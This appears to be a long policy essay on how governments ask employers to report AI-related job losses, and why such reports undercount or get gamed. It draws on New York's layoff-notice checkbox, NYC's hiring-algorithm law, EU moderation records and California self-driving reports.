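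In the first eleven months or so after New York added a checkbox for AI or automation to its layoff notices, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none ticked it, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* The employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs*. In May 2026, a legal review, National Law Review's *New York WARN Act*, still found no notice that attributed layoffs to AI or automation. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reported the same on 3 December, though she wrote of "the year since" the change and may have been relying on the spring count.

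It is surprising that none of the 162 employers ticked the box, because the question is so broad. It covers any technology that contributed to the job cuts, not just AI, so a warehouse that let people go after installing a conveyor system should tick it. If 2% of employers that file notices had cut jobs partly because of new technology, and all of them answered accurately, the chance that none of 162 would tick the box would be about one in 26. At 5%, it would be about one in 4,000.

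The form's design makes it easy to leave the box empty. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) told employers in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* that the checkbox was mandatory but that the department had not defined artificial intelligence. The lawyers writing in National Law Review were less sure that employers had to answer, because the legislature never amended the WARN statute to match the form. They also said an employer might not know whether technology had to be the only reason for the layoffs or one of several. The $500-a-day penalty that Gutstein and Uddin describe is for failing to file a notice. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

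Many layoffs are also too small to be reported on the form. A New York employer with at least 50 full-time staff generally has to file when it lays off 25 or more people who make up at least a third of the staff at a site, when it lays off 250 or more, or when a closing affects 25 or more. The insurer could lay off 50 claims staff at a headquarters of 2,000 people without filing, since that is 2.5% of the site. California will ask about AI on its layoff notices from July 2027, but Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the state's size thresholds stay the same.

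### The twelve nurses

On 28 May 2026 Montefiore Medical Center, a hospital in the Bronx, told 12 nurses in writing that it would eliminate their positions in 45 days. The nurses reviewed patient files to show insurers that care was medically necessary. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association, said that software from the company Datavant would replace them. The hospital called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" in Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026) and described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. New York's threshold is 25 layoffs, so on these numbers the hospital did not have to file a WARN notice or tick the box on it.

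These layoffs should be about as easy to attribute to AI as any. Marilyn Shuler, one of the nurses, told The Real News Network that she and her colleagues expected the software only to help clear a backlog from a 41-day strike. When the caseload returned to normal, the hospital told them to keep using it, then laid off the whole unit. Because the caseload was normal and the unit did one self-contained job, the hospital would probably have needed about 12 reviewers without the software.

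But the two sides disagree about whether the software is AI. A Montefiore nurse told the Bronx Times that management had said it wasn't, while Datavant's website describes the company as an AI platform. Management also had a reason to avoid calling it AI, since the contract that ended the strike included safeguards against AI, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). New York's reporting bill has no minimum number of layoffs, so the hospital would have to report the 12 jobs if a non-profit counts as a "business entity" and the hospital conceded that the software was AI.

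### How Challenger counts AI job cuts

New York's form shows no AI layoffs, but a widely quoted national count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas shows 142,393 between January and November 2026. Employers pay the firm to help laid-off staff find new work. Every month it adds up the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason each employer gave, such as restructuring, closures, tariffs, economic conditions or AI. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts all announced cuts for the same period at 692,510, so employers cited AI for 21% of them. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) cautions that the count relies on employers' stated reasons and does not independently measure what drove each cut.

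Challenger's figures vary sharply from month to month because it counts announcements. Employers had cited AI for 112,713 cuts by the end of July. They cited it for only about 8,700 in August, September and October together, then for 20,992 in November, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. The jump probably reflects a few large companies announcing plans in November rather than a sudden change in how fast software was replacing people. Procter & Gamble, for example, said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies had their highest monthly total since at least 2012, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, led all states. If Challenger counted the plan in full, November's figure includes four years of future job losses.

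Announced cuts are also a small part of all layoffs. Gallup cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026. At that pace there would have been about 21 million in eleven months. Challenger's total would be about 3% of that, and the cuts blamed on AI about 0.7%.

The 21% share isn't the right comparison for New York's zero either, because most of the New York notices date from 2025. In the first eleven months of 2025, employers cited AI for 54,694 of 1,170,821 announced cuts, or about 5%. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) attributes another 293,753 to the federal government's efficiency drive, and excluding those cuts raises AI's share to about 6%. If New York's private employers had cited AI at these rates, it would have accounted for some 1,300 to 1,800 of the 28,300 workers in their notices. The gap to explain is therefore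 perhaps 1,500 workers, and two or three large employers could account for all of it.

### Why the two counts disagree

Part of the answer is probably that AI has caused few mass layoffs. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labor data doesn't show AI replacing workers en masse. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents to the consultancy's 2025 survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% in the 2026 survey said it had. Many of New York's notices also give reasons that make AI an unlikely cause, such as a bankruptcy, a lost contract or a move. This could explain nearly all of the empty boxes. But if 14% of organisations were reporting AI reductions of some size, the fact that none of the 162 employers did, when all were cutting jobs, needs some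 further explanation.

Employers can also blame AI for a layoff before any AI does the work. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*, argued from a survey of executives that companies were cutting staff in anticipation of what AI might soon do. A company might dismiss 100 people in January because it expects a model to do their jobs by the summer. If its press release mentions AI, Challenger counts 100 AI cuts. An employer that ticks the box on New York's form is asked which technologies it has implemented, and in January this company has implemented none. Under S. 3108, the company would report layoffs due to AI's "replacement or automation" of workers' functions, and it could argue that none had happened yet. When the model arrives in the summer, those workers are already gone, so the company might never report the 100 jobs.

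In some layoffs that firms connect to AI, AI never replaces the workers, even later. The research firm Gartner studied nearly 1.4 million jobs and found that 21% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 and 13% in the second were related to AI, according to CFO Brew. Repositioning, Gartner's term for when a company, usually in technology, shrinks an older business to put more money into AI, accounted for 17 of the 21 percentage points in the first half and 7 of the 13 in the second. The remaining 4% and 6% of layoffs had some other link to AI. These figures are close to Challenger's share for the year, but that may be a coincidence, since Challenger would also count a repositioning if the employer mentioned AI.

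Employers also have reasons to exaggerate or play down AI's role in job cuts, depending on the audience. Investors like to hear that a company needs fewer people because its technology is good, but staff, unions and politicians don't. In early 2024 Carol Tomé, chief executive of the delivery company UPS, said that new technologies including AI had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. A spokesperson later said that AI wasn't replacing workers, Fortune (2024) reported. Before New York's form existed, Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) named employers' reluctance to admit AI job cuts as an obstacle to it.

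*‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* (Zillman, 2026) discusses the opposite temptation, which is to credit AI with ordinary cost-cutting. In a survey of 1,000 hiring managers by the careers site Resume.org, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than money troubles, according to NJBIA, a New Jersey business association. That is weak evidence, since careers sites run such surveys partly for publicity. A Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion gives a stronger hint. Of those that had piloted AI or similar technology, 80% reported workforce reductions, and they cut jobs whether or not the technology was paying off, according to Fortune (2026). *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) also describes firms that cut jobs without productivity gains. If AI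 hasn't made the remaining staff more productive, the company would have needed about as many people without it, so something else probably explains the cuts.

Surveys conducted outside the state filing process also suggest that the zero is too low. Finance chiefs surveyed by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks expected AI to eliminate about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or 0.4% of the total, and 44% of firms planned some AI-related cuts, according to an earlier article in Fortune (2026). In a poll of 1,000 laid-off workers by Resume Genius, another careers site, 22% said their employer had confirmed that AI played a part (CPA Practice Advisor, *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role*, 2026). Even if the true share were a tenth of that, one would expect a few New York employers to have ticked the box.

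Technology probably contributed to a small share of New York's mass layoffs, and employers who could have ticked the box probably had doubts about the question. They also had no reason to answer yes, because the first employer to do so would make national news, while one that leaves the box empty is one of 162. Challenger's figure is probably too high as a count of people whose work AI had taken over, but it isn't an upper limit on the number of jobs lost to AI, because employers rarely announce that they have stopped hiring.

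### The claims department

The insurer example shows how inaccurate the new forms could be even if everyone filled them in honestly. The claims department starts the year with 400 staff. Claims rise by a tenth, so without AI it would need 440. The claims model does 20% of the work, which would otherwise take 88 people, and the chatbot speeds up the adjusters' letters and notes enough to reduce the staff needed by another 62. The insurer lays off 50 people, leaves 60 vacancies unfilled and hires 10 people to look after the model. It ends the year with 300 staff instead of 440, so there are 140 fewer jobs because of AI.

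If each lost job is counted once, either bill could capture a net loss of at most 100 jobs (50 layoffs plus 60 unfilled posts, minus 10 hires). The other 40 are posts that the insurer would have created to handle the extra claims. S. 3108 and New York's bill both count an unfilled post only if someone used to hold it, so these 40 would not appear in a filing. If the insurer had kept all 400 staff and used AI only to absorb the growth, it would correctly report no job losses under either bill, even though the 40 people it would otherwise have hired would be working elsewhere or looking for a job.

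(If the insurer also reported the 50 dismissed workers' posts as unfilled, the double counting would bring the net loss to 150, which is closer to 140, but only by accident.)

The same filing could also overstate the effect. Suppose a second insurer also starts with 400 claims staff, but its claims fall, so it would need only 340 people even without AI. It too lays off 50, leaves 60 posts empty, hires 10 and ends with 300. AI accounts for 40 of the lost jobs. If both insurers treated AI as a partial cause of every cut, they would send New York identical figures, and an official could not tell that AI's effect at one was more than three times its effect at the other.

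The causal wording widens the range further. Suppose that at the first insurer, 20 of the 50 layoffs came when it closed a regional office, and 35 of the 60 vacancies fell under a company-wide hiring freeze. In New York, where AI need only be a cause "in part", a manager should count all 50 layoffs and all 60 vacancies, because the department couldn't have managed with so few people without AI. Under S. 3108, which doesn't define "substantially due", a cautious manager might leave out any with another explanation and report 30 layoffs and 25 vacancies.

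Another manager might defend a narrower reading of the federal bill. The layoff clause covers people whose functions AI has replaced or automated. If every adjuster handled a mix of easy and hard claims, the model automated only part of each adjuster's job. This manager would report no layoffs or unfilled posts due to AI, but would report the 10 new hires, who plainly have jobs because of the model.

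| Who is counting | Laid off | Posts left unfilled | Hired | Net change reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, "in part" | 50 | 60 | 10 | 100 fewer jobs |
| S. 3108, only cuts with no other explanation | 30 | 25 | 10 | 45 fewer jobs |
| S. 3108, only people whose whole job AI took over | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 more jobs |
| Comparison with the 440 needed without AI | | | | 140 fewer jobs |

On the narrowest reading, official statistics would show AI adding jobs to a department where it had removed almost a third of them. I expect the same bias in industries other than insurance.

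A firm can usually identify the people it hired to run AI systems from their job titles, but job losses are harder to attribute to AI because they are spread thinly over many people's work and mixed up with other causes.

The insurer could have calculated the 440 itself. If 400 people handled 400,000 claims last year, or 1,000 each, this year's 440,000 claims would have needed 440 people. This estimate assumes that the mix of claims stayed the same and that the adjusters wouldn't have become faster without AI, but many planning departments make cruder ones. The Business Council's "operationally impossible" is therefore too strong for work that can be counted in units such as claims, calls or invoices. It is closer to the truth for legal advice, marketing or management, which have no obvious unit to count. Neither bill would require a firm to make this calculation or to report the claim numbers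 others would need to make it.

### Reporting facts instead of causes

Lawmakers could instead avoid asking firms which job changes are due to AI. Each firm would report how many people it employs in each occupation and, separately, how much of the work in a few named processes AI does. Analysts would then estimate AI's effect on jobs by comparing firms.

Suppose a labor department collects these figures from 60 insurers. Over a year, claims staff grow by 10% at the 30 without a claims model and fall by 25% at the 30 with one. If the second group would otherwise have grown like the first, AI reduced its claims staff by 35% of their starting level. For an insurer that started with 400 claims staff, that is 140 jobs, including 40 that it would have added without the model. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It uses growth at the other insurers to estimate the jobs that were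 never created.

Firms would also find these questions easier to answer. The payroll system records the number of claims adjusters, which an auditor can check, and the claims system records the share of claims that the model settled. Firms would not have to interpret "substantially" or admit to anything, although they could still deliberately understate their use of AI.

Comparing insurers that have a claims model with those that don't can give a misleading estimate. An insurer that is losing money might buy a model and cut staff for the same reason, and analysts would then blame AI for some cuts that would have happened anyway. Insurers with a model might also lower their prices and take customers from the others, whose staff would then grow more slowly, making the estimate too small. Analysts can reduce the first problem by checking whether staffing in the two groups followed similar paths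 for several years beforehand, which requires data from before the models arrived. Once every insurer has a model, analysts would have to compare heavy users with light ones. The estimate would also be an average for a group of firms, so it couldn't show whether a particular nurse or adjuster lost their job because of AI.

Neither bill would need rewriting to allow this, because both would let officials ask for more information. The Business Council calls that power a "blank check" in New York's case. Officials could also keep the causal questions for a few years and check firms' answers against the estimates. If insurers as a group reported 45 lost jobs for every 140 that the comparison implied, the department would know roughly how far to trust answers to the same question in industries where it had no comparison.

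## Omission, gaming and enforcement

Comparing firms' answers with an independent estimate works only if firms answer. A firm that would rather not disclose its AI use can skip the filing, decide that the rule doesn't cover its system, file using a flattering measure or label, or stay below the size at which the duty begins. Only skipping the filing is always illegal. The other three are usually gaming, which means changing what a firm reports, or how it classifies its activity, without changing what the rule was meant to reveal. Firms have done all four under existing rules.

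### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to score or rank job candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year, post the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

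For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They searched as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' results and emailed employers to ask what the search had missed. In total, 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

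The study couldn't show how many of the other 373 employers were breaking the law. Some probably didn't use such a tool, and some may not have heard of the law. Others may have emailed the notice to applicants, or posted the audit where nobody would find it. The study calls this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell from a missing report whether an employer is exempt or in breach.

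The city's rules make it easy for employers to exempt themselves. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that gives the software's score 51% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 49% must publish an audit, but one that weights them equally need not, and no applicant could tell the two employers apart. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

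Those employers may all have been right, but the published audits give some reason for doubt. Each reports impact ratios. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in American discrimination cases. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with low ratios before the students began searching.

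Keeping a bad audit result private can be cheaper for an employer than publishing it. New York City's maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that used the employer's own audit as evidence could cost more. A company reporting AI job losses to New York State would face a similar choice if the union could read its filing before the next contract talks.

### Thirty-two companies

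In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the city's first two years of enforcing the law. The city's department relied on complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026). Part of the reason was the city's 311 hotline, where 75% of the test calls made by the Comptroller's staff never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. But a better hotline would not have helped most applicants, because they rarely know that software ranked them.

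The department had also reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible violations, some concerning the auditor's independence or the data used. Nobody has ruled on whether these were violations. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison shows how well the city reviewed the reports it had, but not how many employers should have published and didn't.

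The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is a weak defence, because the department relied on complaints to find violations and received two. It also declined a recommendation to look for violations without waiting for complaints.

### "Not automated"

Firms can also file promptly but choose a doubtful label. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send a record to a public database when they remove or restrict content. Platforms must report whether they detected the content automatically and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. This is probably the largest existing test of making firms report whether software did the work.

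Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2024), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, analysed more than 150 million of these records. Most of the recorded decisions relied on automated detection and judgement, but X, formerly Twitter, reported that it used no automation, even though its own transparency report described machine-learning systems that find posts breaking its rules. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, compared 353 million records from the eight largest social media platforms with the platforms' transparency reports. They found many inconsistencies, with the most at X.

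X may not have been lying. Its staff might have confirmed every removal, in which case "not automated" could loosely describe the decision, though not the detection. Or an engineer might have set a default value when X connected its systems to the database. At that volume, software fills in the form, so one person's choice can determine millions of answers. Researchers could spot the problem because European law required X to describe its moderation in two places. An American labor department could copy this cheaply by asking a firm about the same process in two differently worded questions.

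### Miles per disengagement

For more than a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each "disengagement", when the car left self-driving mode and a test driver took over. Companies also reported their mileage, so journalists could rank them by miles per disengagement. Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported 88 disengagements in about 18,000 miles in 2018 and 6 in about 108,000 miles in 2019, raising its average from about 206 miles per disengagement to 18,050. This put it ahead of Waymo, Google's sister company, which drove thirteen times as far and averaged about 13,200 miles per disengagement.

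A ninetyfold improvement in a year is hard to believe, though Baidu's cars may have improved a lot. A company could get the same result without a false entry by testing on quieter roads or counting fewer kinds of takeover. It could also tell test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would improve the figure but make testing more dangerous. Waymo's figure fell from about 30,000 miles between takeovers in 2020 to about 8,000 in 2021, as it expanded its testing in San Francisco, where driving is harder. Someone using these figures to choose the safer car could easily have chosen wrongly.

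California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped disengagement reports in rules approved on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report a takeover only when the test driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably. They must also report hard braking and vehicles that get stuck, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

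The new measures differ in how easily a company could game them. Commenters on the draft rules asked for the malfunction measure, arguing that the old one produced reports of routine events. The malfunction measure still depends on the company's judgement of why the driver took over. A driverless car stuck across a junction has witnesses, and a company can't easily explain away hard braking if the rule defines it by a number in the car's log.

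New York's bill would ask firms about human oversight of their AI. An insurer could truthfully answer that a person reviews every decision, even if its adjusters click "approve" after an average of four seconds. Firms would find it harder to game a request for the median review time from the system's log.

The DMV also dealt with companies that exempted themselves from reporting. Tesla had told the agency that its "Full Self-Driving" software was driver assistance, so the miles customers drove with it didn't appear in the disengagement reports. Under the new rules, the agency may use the manufacturer's demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage to decide whether a vehicle counts as autonomous. A labor department could take the same approach if a firm praised its AI on an investor call and then told the state it had none.

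### Plants that left the data

Most reporting duties apply only above a certain size, to spare small firms the paperwork. American factories must report their releases of a toxic chemical only if they have at least ten full-time employees and handle more than a set amount, which for many uses is 10,000 pounds a year. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000 pounds into the air. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 1,900. It no longer has to report, so the public total falls by 2,000 pounds even though the plant released only 100 pounds less.

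Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that as much as 40% of the apparent fall in Massachusetts's reported chemical releases could come from plants dropping below the reporting thresholds. She chose Massachusetts because the state also makes plants report how much of each chemical they use, so she could see which plants were near the thresholds before they left the data. Her estimate doesn't measure cheating, since a plant can drop below a threshold by using less of a chemical, which is a good result. But anyone who read the total as a measure of pollution could have thought it was falling much faster than it was. Massachusetts still warns in its *2024 Toxics Use Reduction Information Release* that the data give an incomplete picture.

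Under New York's bill, AI layoffs could leave a firm with too few employees to have to report, since the threshold is more than fifty. A private company with 55 staff that dismisses ten because of AI ends the year with 45. The bill doesn't specify a date for counting employees, so the company could argue that it has nothing to file. If a hundred companies did this, the state's report would omit 1,000 jobs lost to AI. The labor department could prevent this by counting employees at the year's highest point, if it has the power to interpret the threshold that way.

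Some firms stay small on purpose. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found a cluster of French firms just below 50 employees, where many labour-law duties begin. Those duties cost far more than filing an annual form, so few New York firms would turn down a good hire to avoid reporting. But a firm with 52 staff might move a few of them to an agency.

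### What it would cost not to file

The New York State Assembly's bill sets a fine of up to $500 for each day a firm fails to report, so a firm that missed a whole year could owe $182,500. But the firm has ninety days after receiving notice of the violation to correct it, and if the correction satisfies the labor commissioner, the commissioner "shall waive or reduce" the fine. Firms therefore have much less reason to file before receiving a notice.

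Suppose a report costs $20,000 to prepare, and a firm that doesn't file has a one-in-ten chance of receiving a notice a year later, at which point it files at once. Filing on time costs the firm $20,000, while waiting costs it $2,000 on average, before any penalty.

| What the commissioner does with the fine | Cost of filing on time | Average cost of waiting | Chance of notice above which filing on time is cheaper |
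|---|---|---|---|
| Charges all $182,500 | $20,000 | $20,250 | About 10% |
| Halves it | $20,000 | $11,125 | About 18% |
| Waives it | $20,000 | $2,000 | None |

The full fine would be just large enough to make filing on time worthwhile. But the bill rules it out for a firm that files within the ninety days, and if firms expect a waiver, waiting is cheaper unless a notice is certain. The clause doesn't limit the relief to a first offence, so a firm could do the same every year. Many companies obey reporting laws without making this calculation, and a large listed company would probably rather pay $20,000 than explain a violation to its board. The calculation matters more for a private firm with sixty staff, which may have dealt with the state only about payroll.

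The grace period would do little harm if every late firm were certain to get a notice. New York employers already send the state a quarterly wage report listing their employees, so the labor department could list the firms with more than fifty employees and write to each one that missed the 1 March deadline. A letter on 2 March would give firms until 31 May, and the department's report would be due four weeks later. The list would leave out private firms that do business in the state but have few or no employees there.

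The bill sets no separate penalty for a vague or false report. A firm that files on time and puts zero in every box owes nothing under the bill, unless the commissioner decides that such a form isn't a report. New York's criminal law does forbid knowingly filing a false document with a public office. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the signer knew the figure was wrong, which would be hard because the bill asks for an estimate of jobs lost "in part" to AI. The cheapest choice for an unscrupulous firm is therefore to file zeros on time, which carries almost no risk. Employers who left New York's layoff checkbox empty had much the same incentive.

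### Checks, and what they miss

Officials have several ways to check a filing.

| Check | What it can catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | New York employers that didn't file, and headcounts that don't match | The reason a job disappeared |
| Vendors' invoices | Firms that buy AI products but report none | Models built in-house, AI features in ordinary software, employees' own accounts |
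| Random audits | Systems left off the form and doubtful readings of the rule | Anything the firm never recorded |
| Signed certification | Few errors directly, but it deters lies the signer would know about | Honest mistakes and generous interpretations |
| Whistleblowers | Misleading labels and hidden motives | Firms where no insider knows what the firm filed |

Payroll matching is the cheapest check because the state already has the data. It can direct inspectors to a firm whose payroll fell by a third in a year when it reported no AI job losses, though it can't prove that the firm lied. Outside measurements have cast doubt on self-reports before. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' reported air pollution with readings from government monitors, and the large drops that factories reported did not always appear in the readings.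 AI job losses have no equivalent of an air monitor. The closest substitute is the comparison between insurers with and without claims models, but it can't verify an individual firm's report.

Random audits are better at measuring dishonesty than at preventing it. If 5% of reports were seriously wrong, sixty random audits would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and 400 would estimate the rate to within about two percentage points. But if 50,000 firms filed, 400 audits would give each firm a 1-in-125 chance of being audited, which wouldn't deter firms unless the penalty were large. The labor department would need random audits to learn how far to trust the totals, and targeted visits to firms whose payroll or public statements look odd. It should also audit firms that claimed to be exempt, which the city's review of 32 companies left out.

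Who pays the auditor also matters. Under Local Law 144, the employer hires the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories also hired their own auditors. Auditors hired in the usual way reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. This is the strongest evidence here that checking can improve both the reports and the conduct behind them. However, a second inspector can't recheck a manager's judgement of why a post stayed empty the way they can recheck a pollution reading.

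A certification requirement makes a named executive sign the report. That executive then has a reason to ask difficult questions before filing, and prosecutors have someone to charge if the report is false. Certification could also make the answers vaguer, because vague statements are harder to prove false and so less risky to sign.

Employees often know things that payroll records don't show. The Montefiore nurses knew when the software had arrived and which files it handled, so they could have contradicted a form that reported no AI job losses. But a protected channel for complaints is useful only if workers can read the filing and their complaints reach the right office. New York's bill doesn't guarantee that workers can read the filing.

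### Whether weak rules get stronger

Supporters of disclosure can argue that even if the first reports are patchy, officials improve a rule once they have one. Some evidence supports this. The US tax service's AI inventory became more complete after its early omissions. California replaced its bad measure, although that took more than a decade. New York City's department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, including closer reviews of bias audits.

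The city has since committed more resources to enforcement. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, has set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), Levine's department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division. The law firm advises clients to inventory their automated hiring tools now and prepare for a call from the department. A credible threat of enforcement can therefore lead companies to look for their own AI before they are fined, or at least lead their lawyers to recommend it.

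It is less clear that reporting itself has improved. The number of reports seems to have been flat at first. Wright and colleagues' pilot search found 19 bias audits a month after enforcement began, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) also gives 19 for the first six months, though the two counts may overlap. Such counts cannot show whether more employers are complying, because nobody knows how many the law covers.

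Outside auditors exposed the gaps in New York City, at the US tax service and in the Dutch register. New York State's bill doesn't require an audit, but the Comptroller can examine state agencies too. The labor department could add questions to the form on its own, so it could also correct a bad question within a year.

Better enforcement would raise reported AI job losses even if actual losses stayed the same, much as more thorough searching enlarged the tax service's AI inventory. If AI displaced 10,000 workers in New York every year, and firms reported 20% of them in the first year and 60% by the third, the official figure would rise from 2,000 to 6,000 and newspapers would report that AI job losses had tripled. The department could prevent this misreading by publishing, beside each total, the share of covered firms that filed and the error rate from its random audits.

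## Why written disclosures turn into boilerplate

A firm can file a disclosure that is on time and true but tells readers almost nothing. New York's bill would require employers to describe what they use AI for, how people oversee it and what protections they have. Companies have answered similar questions about business risks, forced labour and the origin of minerals for decades. Many of their answers are boilerplate, meaning text so general that it would be equally true of most other firms.

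The insurer with the claims model could give either of these invented answers to the item on human oversight:

> We maintain appropriate human oversight of our AI systems, in line with applicable law and industry practice, and review our controls regularly.

> Our claims model decided 264,000 of 440,000 claims last year. It pays claims of up to $5,000 without review, but an adjuster must confirm every refusal. Adjusters reviewed 30,000 proposed refusals, spent a median of 40 seconds on each and overturned 900. We switched the model off for two days in May after it misread a new repair form.

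A bank or a dental chain could file the first answer unchanged. Only this insurer could have written the second, and an official could act on it, for example by asking whether 40 seconds is long enough to notice a wrong refusal.

### How the details disappear

The first answer can replace the second without anyone at the insurer being dishonest. The item doesn't require the insurer to give a number, specify a period or name a system, so both answers satisfy it. The head of claims might well draft the second one, but a lawyer then reviews the draft and sees a risk in nearly every sentence. A customer suing over a refused claim could quote the 40-second figure. If the insurer raises the $5,000 limit in June, the filing will be out of date. The phrase "appropriate human oversight" is hard to prove false, and it will still be usable next year.

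An insurer's lawyer may look at what other insurers have written, because a much longer answer could attract questions. The following year, a compliance manager opens the old file and changes the date. By the third year, the person filling in the form may never have spoken to the claims department.

The answer then goes to a labor department that might have 50,000 filings to review. Since vagueness carries no penalty, the department has little reason to send the answer back, and the insurer has little reason to improve it.

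Boilerplate can also let a firm avoid finding out the facts. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019), a law review article on companies selling securities, examines why issuers keep using boilerplate when it can cost them money and attract lawsuits. Its data best fit the explanation that issuers use boilerplate instead of producing information, which lets them hide something sensitive or cut short their own investigations. The insurer may never have measured how long its adjusters take, and a reader of the first answer couldn't tell whether the firm was hiding a bad figure or had none.

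### What judges and regulators accept

Lawyers have some reason to be cautious because of how American courts treat company warnings. Since 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, has required most listed companies to describe their main risks in the 10-K, their annual report to the SEC. Under official guidance, these descriptions should be specific. The warnings also help protect a company from shareholder lawsuits when its forecasts turn out wrong, if a judge considers them meaningful.

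*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) draws on more than 500 judicial opinions from 1996 to 2015. Judges were less likely to find a company's warnings inadequate if the warnings were longer and less specific. The SEC was less likely to send a critical letter to companies whose wording resembled that of their industry peers. One court accepted a company's text because it was "virtually identical" to language that an appeals court had approved. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told the researchers that the firm keeps a database of clients' risk disclosures and SEC letters that it can use to estimate a client's chance of receiving a letter.

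These are correlations, and the court sample includes only companies that shareholders had sued. The legal protection covers forecasts, which New York's form wouldn't request. But many of the same lawyers would review the form, and they have learned from experience that broad wording is safe.

Fear of lawsuits doesn't always make disclosure worse, though. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared companies at high and low risk of shareholder lawsuits before and after the 2005 requirement. While disclosure was voluntary, the high-risk companies wrote more about their risks, updated the text more and used more readable language. The requirement narrowed the gap, because low-risk companies, which had previously had little reason to bother, began to write more, revise more and write more clearly. The two studies are compatible if the threat of a lawsuit leads companies to mention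 every risk they can think of, while the way judges assess warnings gives them little reason to be precise.

### Longer reports, and a rule without set measures

New disclosure rules have made annual reports much longer. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, examined the filings of 10,452 US companies from 1996 to 2013. The median filing grew from 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. The text also became more repetitive and generic, changed less from year to year, and referred less often to particular people, places, dates or numbers.

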